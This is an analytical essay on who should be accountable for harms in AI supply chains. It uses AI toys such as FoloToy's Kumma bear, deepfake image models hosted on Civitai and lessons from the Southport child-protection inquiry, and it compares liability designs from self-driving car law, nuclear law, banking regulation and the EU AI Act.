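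Amazon first replied that it required sellers to comply with the law. *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 2 December the company had begun requiring brands to get approval before selling an AI toy. Brands had to offer an experience suitable for children, follow privacy laws, obtain parental consent where the law required it, and let parents control their child's activity and data.

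So the platform could act within days once it decided that the problem was partly its own, but its action was rather blunt. A shop that can remove a product quickly can't necessarily tell a well-made AI toy from a bad one. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) lists Miko among the brands whose toys Amazon removed, although Miko says that PIRG's 2026 report credited it with the most consistent safety guardrails. Meanwhile, a few other AI toys stayed on sale, according to Fairplay, one of the groups behind the letter, and eBay had not followed Amazon.

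Better information about testing would help. In Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, Cross says outsiders have "practically no idea" how companies test AI toys before release. She thinks the companies could easily have found many of the problems if they had looked harder.

For now, two states have taken the decision whether to sell certain AI toys away from the companies. California has passed a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain AI companion toys for children under 16, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's moratorium will run for five years from 22 February and covers certain toys for children aged 12 and under. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon will not sell the toys in California once the ban begins.

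### Modified models on a hosting site

OpenAI could at least cut FoloToy off. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that power, and the sites that host modified copies gain some of it. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute used public information about the models on two such sites to count almost 35,000 modified image models that people had trained to produce pictures of particular real people. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of them, and many of the descriptions pointed to sexual use. Most of the models were on a site called Civitai.

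The developers of the original models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, could write conditions into their licences but could not recall a copy once someone had downloaded it. The fine-tuners knew whom they were depicting. The hosting sites' terms already prohibited sexual images of people who had not consented, and the sites could read the same descriptions as the Oxford researchers. The women in the pictures had no contract with anyone involved, and many presumably didn't know the models existed.

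In this case, Civitai had both the information and the power to act. It banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws. One of those laws, the US Take It Down Act, requires websites to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The act covers the images but not the models that can make more of them. Civitai's ban also did not affect copies of the models already on people's computers.

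In the toy case, Amazon could see the listings but not the conversations, so it knew much less about the harm than Civitai did. Saying that "the platform" should have acted is therefore not very useful unless one also asks what that platform could see.

### Why companies lose sight of one another

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but it may know nothing about anyone further away. OpenAI's position on Alilo is an example.

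The horizon makes risk assessments especially difficult. An assessment of a talking toy has to combine what the developer knows about the model with what the toymaker knows about the toy's users. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no company has enough knowledge or control of both production and use, which makes managing the risk "difficult if not impossible". They also note that developers regularly update their models, so even a sound assessment can go out of date without the customer noticing.

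Cobbe and colleagues don't think this ignorance is unavoidable. They observe that companies selling access to AI models typically make few checks on their customers, offer standard contracts, disclaim legal responsibility for what happens, and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service. In their view, these companies arrange their supply chains to keep control while avoiding liability. PIRG's sign-up test fits this account fairly well, since four of the five companies didn't ask new customers whether their product was for children, even though asking takes very little effort.

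Cobbe and colleagues suggest borrowing "know your customer" checks from banking, which require a bank to find out who its clients are. They admit that such checks reach only a step or two along the chain. If Alilo was buying its access from a reseller, OpenAI could have checked the reseller thoroughly without learning about Alilo's bunny.

Potential harms can also go unaddressed because engineers don't see them as part of their job. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about guidelines that tell engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often felt that these questions were beyond their power or outside their job, and some left them to whoever came earlier or later in the chain. Modular work encourages this, because someone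 building a component for use in thousands of products has no particular user to worry about. With only 27 interviews, the study is better evidence of how engineers reason than of how many reason this way. In the Southport inquiry, witnesses from most of the agencies similarly thought that managing AR's risk to others had been somebody else's job.

### How explanations degrade

In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much information would be lost even if every company passed on what it knew. They used the example of a tool that scores job applicants. One company's model reads the CV, another turns the text into ratings, and a third uses the ratings to produce a score. The employer has to explain the score to an applicant but can't examine the earlier models, so it must combine the explanations each company provides.

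An explanation here is a list of numbers showing how the output would change if each input changed slightly. One number might be how much an extra year of experience would add to the score. Companies estimate these numbers by making small changes to the inputs, so each estimate contains some error. To explain the final score, the employer multiplies the lists together along the chain, which also multiplies the errors.

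For a single line of *d* models, Hopkins and colleagues proved that the expected error in the final explanation is at most

C^(d−1) × E + K × (1 + C + C² + … + C^(d−2))

E is the error in the first company's explanation, and C and K are constants that depend on the models and on how noisy the estimates are. The first term is the original error after it has passed through every later stage, and the second covers the new errors that later companies add. If C is 1.5 and there are six models, the original error can grow to about 7.6 times its size, and the new errors can add about 13 times K. Whenever C is above 1, the possible error grows faster with each extra company. If C is below 1, the original error shrinks at each stage, so a long chain does not always produce a large error.

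The researchers then simulated chains that varied in length and in the number of suppliers feeding each model. They used small neural networks and artificial data, and ran 50 trials of 100 cases each. For every case they compared the combined explanation with one calculated by someone who could examine the whole system. The two pointed in increasingly different directions as the chains grew longer or each model had more suppliers. An applicant who followed the combined explanation would also consistently have had to change more about themselves to reverse a rejection than one who followed the whole-system explanation.

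The simulation's result is clear but covers only a narrow kind of information. The companies in it were all honest and passed on everything they had been asked for, and the final explanation still got worse. People in the Southport case lost information in other ways. In spring 2022, for instance, the mental health service replied to AR's school but left out the knife incident, and no formula for multiplying errors describes that omission. The simulation does suggest that a rule requiring every company to explain its part could leave the last company with a poor explanation even if everyone obeyed.

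### Choices that later companies inherit

The second case study in Hopkins and colleagues is about choices rather than messages. A developer trains a model so that its predictions hardly depend on a person's sex. A health company then fine-tunes the model and wants its predictions to differ by sex, because some disease risks do, but not to depend on age.

The health company can undo the developer's choice, but it may pay for this elsewhere. Let u be the largest effect that sex has on the developer's predictions, v the largest effect it has on the fine-tuned model's predictions, and w the largest effect of age on the fine-tuned model's predictions. Let r be the overall size of the weights that the health company puts on the features it inherits. Hopkins and colleagues proved that

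(v ÷ u) × A ≤ r ≤ w × B

where A and B depend on the details of the models. Bringing back the effect of sex makes v larger, which pushes r up. But r can't exceed w × B, so w can't be smaller than (v ÷ u) × (A ÷ B). If A and B stay the same, doubling the effect of sex doubles the smallest effect of age that the company can achieve. The more strictly the developer removed the effect of sex in the first place, the smaller u is and the worse this trade-off becomes.

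The theorem assumes that fine-tuning only changes how much weight the model gives to features it already has. Companies can often change the features too, so the theorem is only suggestive for toymakers. Cross says that the models in these toys are designed for adults. A toymaker can put filters around such a model but can't start over with one designed for a five-year-old. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews media for families, found that every AI toy it tested had guardrails around sensitive topics, but that 27% of the toys' outputs were not appropriate for children.

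Neither the developer nor the health company in the health example has done anything wrong. Reviewers looking for a firm that made a mistake might not find one, much as the separate meetings about AR each produced a fairly defensible decision.

Even working out which companies to ask is difficult, whereas reviewers looking into a child's death in England can usually begin with a list of the agencies that knew the family. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 major model providers and searched for public documents about their links to other organisations. They used software to extract the links from more than 13,000 documents and mapped about 9,700 organisations. The map leaves out private deals and is most complete around the large providers, so it is likely to miss a small toymaker that buys access through a reseller.

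### A known child and millions of unknown users

That list exists because public agencies have duties towards particular children, such as a council's section 47 duty to make enquiries. An AI developer mostly has contracts with customers and may not know that a given child has ever used its model.

The lessons about handling individual cases are weaker for AI companies. Much of the advice from child protection inquiries concerns who should attend a meeting, keep the child's history and visit the home, but nobody can call a meeting about a child whom none of the companies has noticed. The companies could try harder to identify their users, but then a toymaker, a developer and perhaps several other firms would hold detailed records about children, most of whom were never in danger.

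Competition may also discourage AI suppliers from warning each other about customers. FoloToy lost OpenAI as a supplier and apparently found another within weeks. When AR changed schools, The Acorns School sent his safeguarding record to Presfield High, although nobody there opened it in time. OpenAI seems to have had no similar duty to warn FoloToy's next supplier, and it had little commercial reason to help a competitor choose its customers.

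Information about a product is easier to share than information about a child. Presfield could not get AR's history from social services without a parent's consent. A warning that a particular toy bear gives instructions for lighting matches doesn't need to name any child, and it is useful to every family that owns the bear.

The lesson about ownership applies even more strongly to AI companies. Several agencies had legal duties that touched on AR, yet none took responsibility for the risk he posed to others. AI companies often start without even overlapping duties to the child. In a March letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) urged the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to act against AI toy sellers that engaged in unfair or deceptive practices. A duty not to mislead or mistreat customers falls short of a duty to find out whether a child is safe. But a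 company can be made responsible for a toy while it is still being designed, whereas child protection agencies can't assign responsibility for a child they haven't yet heard of.

### Who does the harm

Victoria Climbié, Sara Sharif and Malachi Subecz died because adults hurt them and the agencies failed to stop it. But Kumma produced the harmful words itself, so its makers were more like a company selling a dangerous toy than a social worker visiting a dangerous home.

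AI companies have a weaker claim to the gentle treatment that child protection reviews give professionals. Social workers can't choose which families live in their area, and parents may lie to them or refuse to open the door. FoloToy, by contrast, chose to make a talking bear for children, chose the model and could have tested it for longer. A company may still deserve protection when it reports its own mistakes, but it can't say, as a social worker can, that somebody else was causing the harm.

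The lessons about disguised compliance by parents also need care when applied to AI companies, because a company can sincerely try to repair a chatbot and fail. Alilo promised a review and its toy failed again, but this doesn't show that the promise was insincere.

Testing, though, is far more useful for AI toys than in child protection. Researchers can ask a toy the same question a hundred times before it goes on sale and repeat the test after every update, but they can't repeat a childhood with a different social worker. Common Sense Media could report a percentage because it could count both good and bad outputs, while case reviews have no comparable record of the cases that went well. The percentage describes testers' conversations, which would differ from a real child's, but it is still a better starting point than a collection of reports about the worst outcomes. PIRG also found the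 problem with Kumma without a death prompting the investigation.

Some AI harms do involve a person outside the system. The people who trained image models on particular women meant to produce those pictures, so the developers and hosting sites were closer to agencies that had failed to stop an abuser. The lawsuits in which families blame Character.AI's chatbots for harm to teenagers fall somewhere between those cases and the bear. The inquiries' experience of mixed causes is more relevant to such cases than to the bear.

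### Withdrawing a product everywhere

FoloToy could change the safety rules for every connected bear through its cloud system, and OpenAI could remotely end FoloToy's access to its models. By contrast, a council that discovers a mistake in how it assesses families has to retrain its staff and go back to the families one at a time.

Agencies in the inquiries often lacked staff, legal powers or a parent's consent. A company that controls the software has fewer obstacles, so it is harder to excuse for doing nothing after a warning. It makes sense to ask who had the power to switch the product off and whether anyone had told them to do so. The lessons about thresholds are weaker for AI companies, because councils ration help and have to decide which children need it most, while a filter can protect a child at low risk for about the same cost as a child at high risk.

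But central control also spreads mistakes. A bad update can reach every owner on the same day, whereas a social worker's misjudgement affects the families they see. Cobbe and colleagues warn that faults in AI services carry over to the applications that rely on them, and that customers may not know about a fault until they notice something odd. Someone reviewing one child's conversations could easily miss that the same fault was affecting thousands of other children.

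Updates can also remove the evidence. The bear that PIRG tested in November 2025 no longer behaves the same way, so an investigator who buys one today will learn little about what a child heard then. Old case files are often incomplete, but new versions don't replace them. AI companies therefore have even more reason to follow the inquiries' lesson about keeping a usable history.

Withdrawal has its limits too. FoloToy resumed sales with a model that outsiders couldn't identify, and Civitai couldn't delete copies from people's computers. Amazon removed listings from its site, but that didn't recover the toys already sold. The groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay had also asked them to warn families who had already bought the toys and to offer refunds.

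## The case for one accountable owner

When PIRG's researchers heard a teddy bear explain how to light a match, they could have told the toymaker, the company behind the model, a shop or a regulator, but none of them was clearly responsible for making sure the problem was fixed. Concerns about AR had the same problem for years. The Southport Inquiry found that they lacked a "destination", meaning a person or agency clearly responsible for getting the danger assessed quickly and, as far as possible, removed.

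Fulford calls this failure of ownership the most important conclusion of his first phase. In Parliament on the day he published, the MP Adnan Hussain summarised it as "when everyone was responsible, no one was accountable" (Parallel Parliament, *Southport Inquiry Debate*, 2026). The Home Office later took a similar view, blaming the lack of a clear owner for "a culture of complacency" (*Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry*, 2026).

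### Why one owner might do better

Supporters of a single owner argue first that a teacher or toy tester with a worry needs to know whom to tell, and that whoever is told must not be able to reply that it is somebody else's job. The Acorns School took its concerns about AR to most of the many places available to it, but each could turn him away because he did not meet its own criteria.

Supporters also argue that when people share a duty, each leaves it to the others, and an experiment supports part of this. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom until one voice, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people could hear it too.

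That is weaker evidence for a single owner than it sounds, because sharing a duty can make each person less reliable without making the group less reliable. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. This is almost the same as the victim's chance of getting help from a single listener.

The agencies around AR, however, influenced one another's decisions. The students could not know whether anyone else had gone for help, whereas Prevent's officers knew that other services were involved and treated this as a reason to close the case. Lancashire police stepped back once they had told the council. When each body is reassured by the others' involvement, they can all step back together, and adding another body may even make things worse. This supports having one accountable owner more strongly than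 the experiment alone does.

An accountable owner also has a reason to collect what the others know. Each agency in Southport needed only enough of AR's history to decide whether he met its own criteria. Someone responsible for the overall danger would have needed all of it, and would have had reason to chase the missing search records and the unreturned calls. But this works only if the owner can't use ignorance as an excuse. A company that is accountable only for the risks it knew about may prefer not to ask, and most of the companies in PIRG's sign-up test did not ask.

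### What the Southport recommendation asks for

Fulford's first recommendation is more tentative than the argument behind it. He recommended only that the inquiry's second phase consider which "single agency or structure" should keep records on children and young people who pose "a high risk of serious harm", follow their cases and co-ordinate what services do about them. Under the Southport Inquiry report, ministers could make an existing agency the lead, expand or copy the multi-agency scheme for dangerous offenders, or set up something new. Fulford thinks the job would most likely fall to an identified individual inside whichever body they choose.

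The owner would make sure that somebody completed an assessment of the young person's risk, that information reached the people who needed it, and that agencies carried out the resulting plan. It would hold those agencies to account but would not take over the work of the police or the health service. In the terms used earlier, Fulford wants the owner to have a duty to act and an obligation to explain, but does not recommend making it liable to pay compensation to victims.

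Dr Anthony Molyneux, of AR's mental health service, suggested addressing the information problem with a unified system through which public agencies could see one another's records. Fulford thought this was probably unachievable, for reasons of principle and practicality. He thought a single shared risk assessment, co-ordinated by one responsible agency, would be a proportionate way to get the same result.

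The second phase of the Southport Inquiry formally began on 8 July 2026 (Landmark Chambers, *Phase 2 of the Southport Inquiry Begins*, 2026). The inquiry's *Approach to the Phase 2 Terms of Reference* (2026) limits this part of its work to people aged 25 or under who are at risk of extreme violence and are not driven mainly by ideology. The inquiry will also look at how to get agencies to manage a risk themselves instead of referring it on. Its report is due in spring 2027. Meanwhile, a Home Office taskforce is examining who owns a risk when a case passes from one agency to another.

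Even a single owner's remit will end somewhere. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament that Prevent would keep the lead wherever a person met its threshold. Another body would presumably take the remaining cases, and someone would have to decide which of the two was responsible for a boy like AR. *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss* (Lucas, 2026) reports that Kate Dixon, a director at the Department for Education, told the inquiry in October that Prevent should expand to cover children who are fixated on extreme violence but have no ideology. That would close one gap, though it would probably bring many more children into a counter-terrorism programme.

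"One owner" can mean even more things for AI than it does in Southport. Under existing law, the owner could be a company that is responsible for a product, a company that alone pays for an accident, a named manager, or a public authority.

### A company that answers for the car

Self-driving cars also have a long supply chain, with separate firms making sensors, maps, software and the car itself. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every vehicle authorised to drive itself must at all times have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains that this entity is the company that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation. A car can't get permission to drive itself until a company takes on this role, so nobody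 has to work out after a crash which firm was in charge.

The company must be of good repute and good financial standing, and able to do the job. Its name goes on a public register, so people know whom to warn. If it falls short, the transport secretary can suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and can suspend it on suspicion alone while investigating. Ministers can also order redress for people who suffer a loss. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a law firm's guide, adds that even "inconvenience" or "annoyance" can count as a loss.

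The heaviest penalties are for giving the government false safety information or withholding information it has required. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 14 if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Companies can face an unlimited fine in the higher courts. These offences directly address a problem found throughout AI supply chains, where a firm may know about a weakness and keep quiet for commercial reasons.

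The self-driving entity is not quite a single owner. For journeys with nobody in the car ready to take over, ministers can also require a licensed operator, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the road. The vehicle's insurer, rather than the self-driving entity, pays the victim first under *Automated vehicles: liability of insurers etc*, the opening part of an Act of 2018. Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* notes that the insurer can then claim from anyone else liable for the accident, such as the manufacturer or the software developer. So the victim has one company to claim from, the regulator has another to question, and neither has to wait for the firms to resolve their disputes.

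Most of this is not yet in force. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The authorisation rules have not taken effect, and the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) left the details of the process for later. Full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Britain therefore has no record yet of how well its detailed design for an accountable owner works.

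The legal scholar Andrea Bertolini has proposed something similar for AI more widely. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), Bertolini's study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, argues for holding a single operator strictly liable for a high-risk AI system, which means that the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The proposal puts more weight on compensation than the British car law does. It is not EU law, and the European Commission withdrew its own, milder proposal for an AI liability directive in 2025.

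One objection is that the owner may not control what it owns. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, carries a review of Cobbe and colleagues' supply chain paper that raises this problem. On the reviewer's reading, it may be impossible to identify even which combination of companies caused a particular output, so rules that focus on one company will probably be both insufficient and unfair unless they account for how the companies depend on each other. Reed and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that a responsible party needs knowledge and control at the same time.

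This is a good argument against blaming an owner for everything, but a weaker one against having an owner. A car company doesn't write its suppliers' software, but it can refuse to put a car forward for approval until the suppliers have told it enough. FoloToy could not have made OpenAI explain how it trained GPT-4o, but it could have tested the finished bear for longer and decided not to sell it. Fulford's proposed agency wouldn't command the police or the health service either. An owner needs enough control to stop the product and enough authority to get answers, and a law can supply some of both.

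### The nuclear operator

Nuclear law takes single ownership furthest. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, which Britain applies through the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, the operator of a nuclear site is liable for the damage from an accident even if it was not careless, and almost nobody else is liable. Lawyers call this "channelling". A family near the plant has to prove that the accident caused its loss, but not which valve failed or who made it. The operator can generally recover money only from a supplier whose contract provides for it or from an individual who meant to cause the damage.

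In return, the operator's liability for an accident is usually capped. The revised convention requires the cap to be at least €700 million, and the operator must hold insurance or other financial security to cover it. The operator's site licence separately sets out its safety duties, which the nuclear regulator enforces.

Governments chose this design partly to get an industry started, since suppliers were reluctant to risk ruin over one component. The 2011 Fukushima accident tested Japan's version, which did not cap the operator's liability. The operator, TEPCO, was liable for all of the damage but could not afford to pay for it, so the state financed much of the compensation and took a controlling stake in the company in 2012. About 3,800 people tried suing the reactor makers General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi instead, and a Tokyo court dismissed their claim in 2016. It helped victims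 a lot to know exactly whom to claim against, but making one company liable did not guarantee that it had enough money to compensate them.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes applying this approach to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would have limited, strict and exclusive liability for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and would have to insure against them. Trout expects the insurers to act partly as regulators, since they would want to know what they were covering. This remains a proposal, and its threshold is far above any harm an AI teddy bear is likely to cause.

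Making one party exclusively liable gives everyone else less reason to be careful. A valve maker that nobody can sue, for example, has one less reason to check its valves. If AI law channelled all liability to developers, a toymaker would have less reason to test its toy, and a developer that could not see the toy would pay for the consequences. A related problem arose in the Southport case, where Lancashire's community safety team treated Prevent as the lead agency although Prevent had not accepted that role.

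Supporters can answer that an owner facing a large bill will police its suppliers through contracts, and that insurers will inspect them. That is plausible for a nuclear operator buying valves, but much less so for a toymaker buying access to a model on a developer's standard terms. The British car rules handle this better, because the insurer pays the victim and can then pursue the supplier at fault. Channelling makes most sense where the sums are so large that nobody would insure every firm in the chain separately. For ordinary harms, the law can give victims a single place to claim without excusing the other companies.

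### A named manager, and the moral crumple zone

A company can also divide responsibility among so many of its people that no one is accountable. In 2013, after the financial crisis, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with what is now the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect for banks in 2016 and later expanded to most other financial firms.

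Regulators must approve each senior manager, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine the manager or ban them from the industry. The regulator must prove that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken. Parliament originally legislated to make managers prove they had taken those steps, but removed that requirement in 2016.

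A failed computer migration at the bank TSB involved a chain of suppliers similar to the AI supply chain. When TSB moved its customers to a new system in April 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts. TSB had relied on a supplier called SABIS, which relied on dozens of subcontractors. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he had not made sure TSB got enough assurance that SABIS was ready. Abarca had accepted too easily that others had done their part, and he was held accountable even though he did not build the system or run the supplier. OpenAI similarly left the safety of children to toymakers it had barely checked.

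The regime already covers a bank's use of AI. In 2022 British financial regulators asked whether AI needed a dedicated senior manager, and most respondents thought the existing roles were enough. But in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Financial Conduct Authority to spell out what it expects of senior managers when AI harms customers. The authority's own Mills Review, quoted by Reed and colleagues, warns of a gap between the decisions AI systems make and regulators' ability to find a person responsible for them. Outside finance, no general British law requires an AI company to name an accountable senior manager.

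Naming one person as accountable can go wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on a human who had little control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

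One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at a height where they had little practice doing so. They did make mistakes, but Elish argues that calling the crash pilot error hides how the system had left them with a rare, confusing emergency and few of the skills to deal with it.

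The car law partly protects people in that position. *Criminal Liability for Vehicle Use* (2024), the second part of the same Act, provides that a person sitting ready to take over is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. There are exceptions, notably for someone who doesn't take over when the car demands it. But the authorisation rules must aim to ensure that the person can notice the demand and has enough time to respond, and that the car copes safely if they don't.

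The same Act, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, is tougher on people inside the company. Regulations may require the self-driving entity to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it gives the government. If the company commits an information offence, the nominee is also guilty unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. A court must ignore the company's due diligence defence when it considers the nominee's case, so in principle the company could escape conviction while the nominee did not. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it. The nominee must agree to the role, but an ambitious employee may not feel free to refuse.

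The pilots Elish describes were close to the machine but had little say over its design. A chief executive who approves a launch is in nearly the opposite position, so naming senior people is less likely to create a crumple zone than naming junior ones. A "responsible AI lead" who signs the safety assessment but has no budget and cannot delay the product could still become one. A fair rule would name someone with the power to stop a release and punish a failure to take reasonable steps, not every bad outcome.

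As well as being unfair, relying on one person can fail when that person is away. Presfield High had a named safeguarding lead, and the warning about AR went to her alone while she was off sick. A company that names an owner also needs to name a deputy.

### A public body that owns the risk

Fulford's proposal is closest to a public authority responsible for managing a danger across many organisations. For AI, such an authority could approve products before sale, collect complaints and test results, keep a register of which model each product uses, and order a product off the market.

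In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an American agency, modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, that could keep some algorithms off the market until they were shown to be safe and effective. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, drew on the same agency in *Safe before sale* (2023), which looked at how to regulate the large models that other products depend on. The law has long required this kind of approval for medicines, but Britain has no equivalent for AI products in general. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models but can't order one off the market.

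When OpenAI cut FoloToy off in the Kumma case, a regulator could have told FoloToy's next supplier why and required FoloToy to disclose which model was in the bear. None of the companies had much reason to share this information.

It's harder to say what would happen if the body failed. A minister might sack its head, a court might overturn an unlawful decision, and an inquiry might eventually publish a severe report, but victims would seldom get compensation from the body. An approval system also gives companies a new reason to relax, since a toymaker, for example, can point to its certificate. The costs of approval fall most heavily on small firms, and the Jotwell review warns that rules aimed at the dominant companies in a supply chain can help them keep out competitors.

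The car law suggests that ministers can have both a public owner and a private one, each doing a job the other could not do well. The transport secretary will authorise vehicles, keep the register, investigate problems and assess the whole fleet's performance each year. The self-driving entity will answer for its own vehicles.

### Choosing among the companies

If the law is to make one company accountable, a good candidate would know how people use the product and be able to change it. It would also have enough money to compensate anyone who was hurt, and be somewhere a court could make it pay. Companies in different parts of the supply chain tend to meet different criteria.

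| Test | Developer | Deployer | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows how people use the product | Often little, unless it asks its customers | Usually the most, since it chose the audience | Sees the listing and the complaints |
| Can change the product | Can retrain the model or cut off access, but can't recall published weights | Can change instructions, filters and age checks, but rarely the model itself | Can only refuse or remove it |
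| Can pay | Usually, if it is a large company | Varies widely, and may be a start-up | Usually, if it is a large shop |
| Courts can reach it | Usually, if it is a large company with local offices | Uncertain if it sells from abroad | Usually, where it has a local business |

In the Kumma case, FoloToy knew the most about the product. It designed a talking bear for children, whereas OpenAI sold access to a general-purpose model and may not have looked closely at what FoloToy was doing with it. A shop would have known it was selling a toy, but not what the toy said after an hour of conversation.

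FoloToy also had the most useful power, because it could rewrite the safety rules in every connected bear. OpenAI cut FoloToy off, but that did not keep the toys off sale for long. Making the developer the accountable owner would also have been difficult, because after that outsiders no longer knew who the developer was, while FoloToy's role stayed the same.

The other two tests favour OpenAI. FoloToy, which sells $99 bears, might not survive a large award of damages, while OpenAI could easily pay one. An American family could sue OpenAI in California, where it is based. To collect damages from FoloToy, the family might have to pursue it in Singapore, which would be worth the cost only after a terrible injury. A large shop would also be easy to sue and able to pay, but it would be liable for conversations it had never heard.

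Putting OpenAI in charge of the bear because it has money would get some families paid, but it would leave the day-to-day decisions with FoloToy, which has less to lose. FoloToy is the better owner if the law can make up for its weaknesses, and the self-driving rules show how. Before a company sells an AI toy, the law could require it to prove that it has enough insurance, put its name on a public register, and appoint a representative in the buyer's country. EU product safety law already requires most consumer goods from abroad to have a "responsible person" in the EU, who checks the paperwork and deals with the authorities.

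Under these tests, the accountable owner would not always be the deployer. Many of the people who trained image models on particular women would be hard to identify, and few could pay. The hosting site, Civitai, was probably the best available owner in that case, even though it had trained none of the models. A law that always held the same party in the supply chain responsible would get one of these cases wrong.

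Somebody also has to make sure that there is an accountable owner. For toys, the shop is well placed to do this, even though it would make a poor owner itself. Amazon has already begun asking AI toy brands to get approval before they sell, and it could refuse any toy that has no registered, insured company responsible for it. It could do this without monitoring the toys' conversations.

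## The case for dividing duties by role

Even if the law made FoloToy responsible for every Kumma bear, FoloToy could not retrain the OpenAI model the bear uses or find out everything OpenAI had learned while testing it. OpenAI did not design the bear or choose its customers. No one company controls the whole chain, so some people argue that each should be responsible for the part it knows and controls.

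### What each company can see and change

BSA, which represents software companies, argues for dividing duties by role in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*. Its members would have to carry out many of the duties the paper discusses. The paper argues that a company can only meet obligations that fit the information it has and its place in the chain, and that customers are safer when the company best placed to spot a risk is responsible for dealing with it. Its last reason, that such rules are workable, mostly follows from the other two.

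BSA describes three kinds of company. A developer knows how it built its model but generally not how other firms use it. An "integrator" builds the model into an application, as FoloToy did, and knows what it changed but has little direct view of how the model was trained or how customers use the product. BSA uses "deployer" only for the business that uses the finished application, which sees the outputs, hears the complaints, and can tell whether people are using the tool as intended.

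Dividing duties by role works well for BSA's own examples, such as a bank that uses AI to decide on loans or an office that uses it to summarise contracts. A bank has staff who can check the results and a legal department that can complain to the supplier. The user of a talking toy bear is a child, who can't do either.

An earlier paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), paid more attention to the weaker companies in the chain. It responded to British plans that focused on the companies selling AI products and services to customers. Brown warned that some of these companies, perhaps small British businesses, would lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. Regulators should therefore require suppliers to pass critical information down the chain, and companies further down need a way to report problems back up to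 whoever can fix them.

One of Brown's examples is a hospital tool that looks for cancer in lung X-rays and uses another company's voice recognition model to record doctors' comments. If the tool kept mishearing one medical term, the hospital would notice first, but perhaps only the voice recognition company could correct the model, and the hospital may have no contract with it. BSA expects deployers to receive complaints from users, but does not explain how those complaints should reach the developer.

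More recently, the lawyer Fabian Teichmann proposed in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) that duties be allocated by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A developer can foresee that a language model might produce toxic text, for instance, while a hospital controls whether a doctor checks the model's advice. But these principles can assign the same duty to different companies. FoloToy had the most control over what kind of product Kumma was, while OpenAI was far more capable of studying how the model behaved.

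### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide models, companies that provide finished systems, and organisations that use those systems.

Under the EU AI Act, a model provider such as OpenAI must document how it trained and tested a general-purpose model and give information to companies that build on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning the risk that the most advanced models could significantly affect the EU market. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. The Act exempts some openly released models from the documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk.

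The system provider is usually the company that sells the finished product under its own name. Its main duties apply only if the system is "high-risk", a category that covers certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and some AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, write instructions and technical documents, make human oversight possible, and show that the system meets the rules before selling it.

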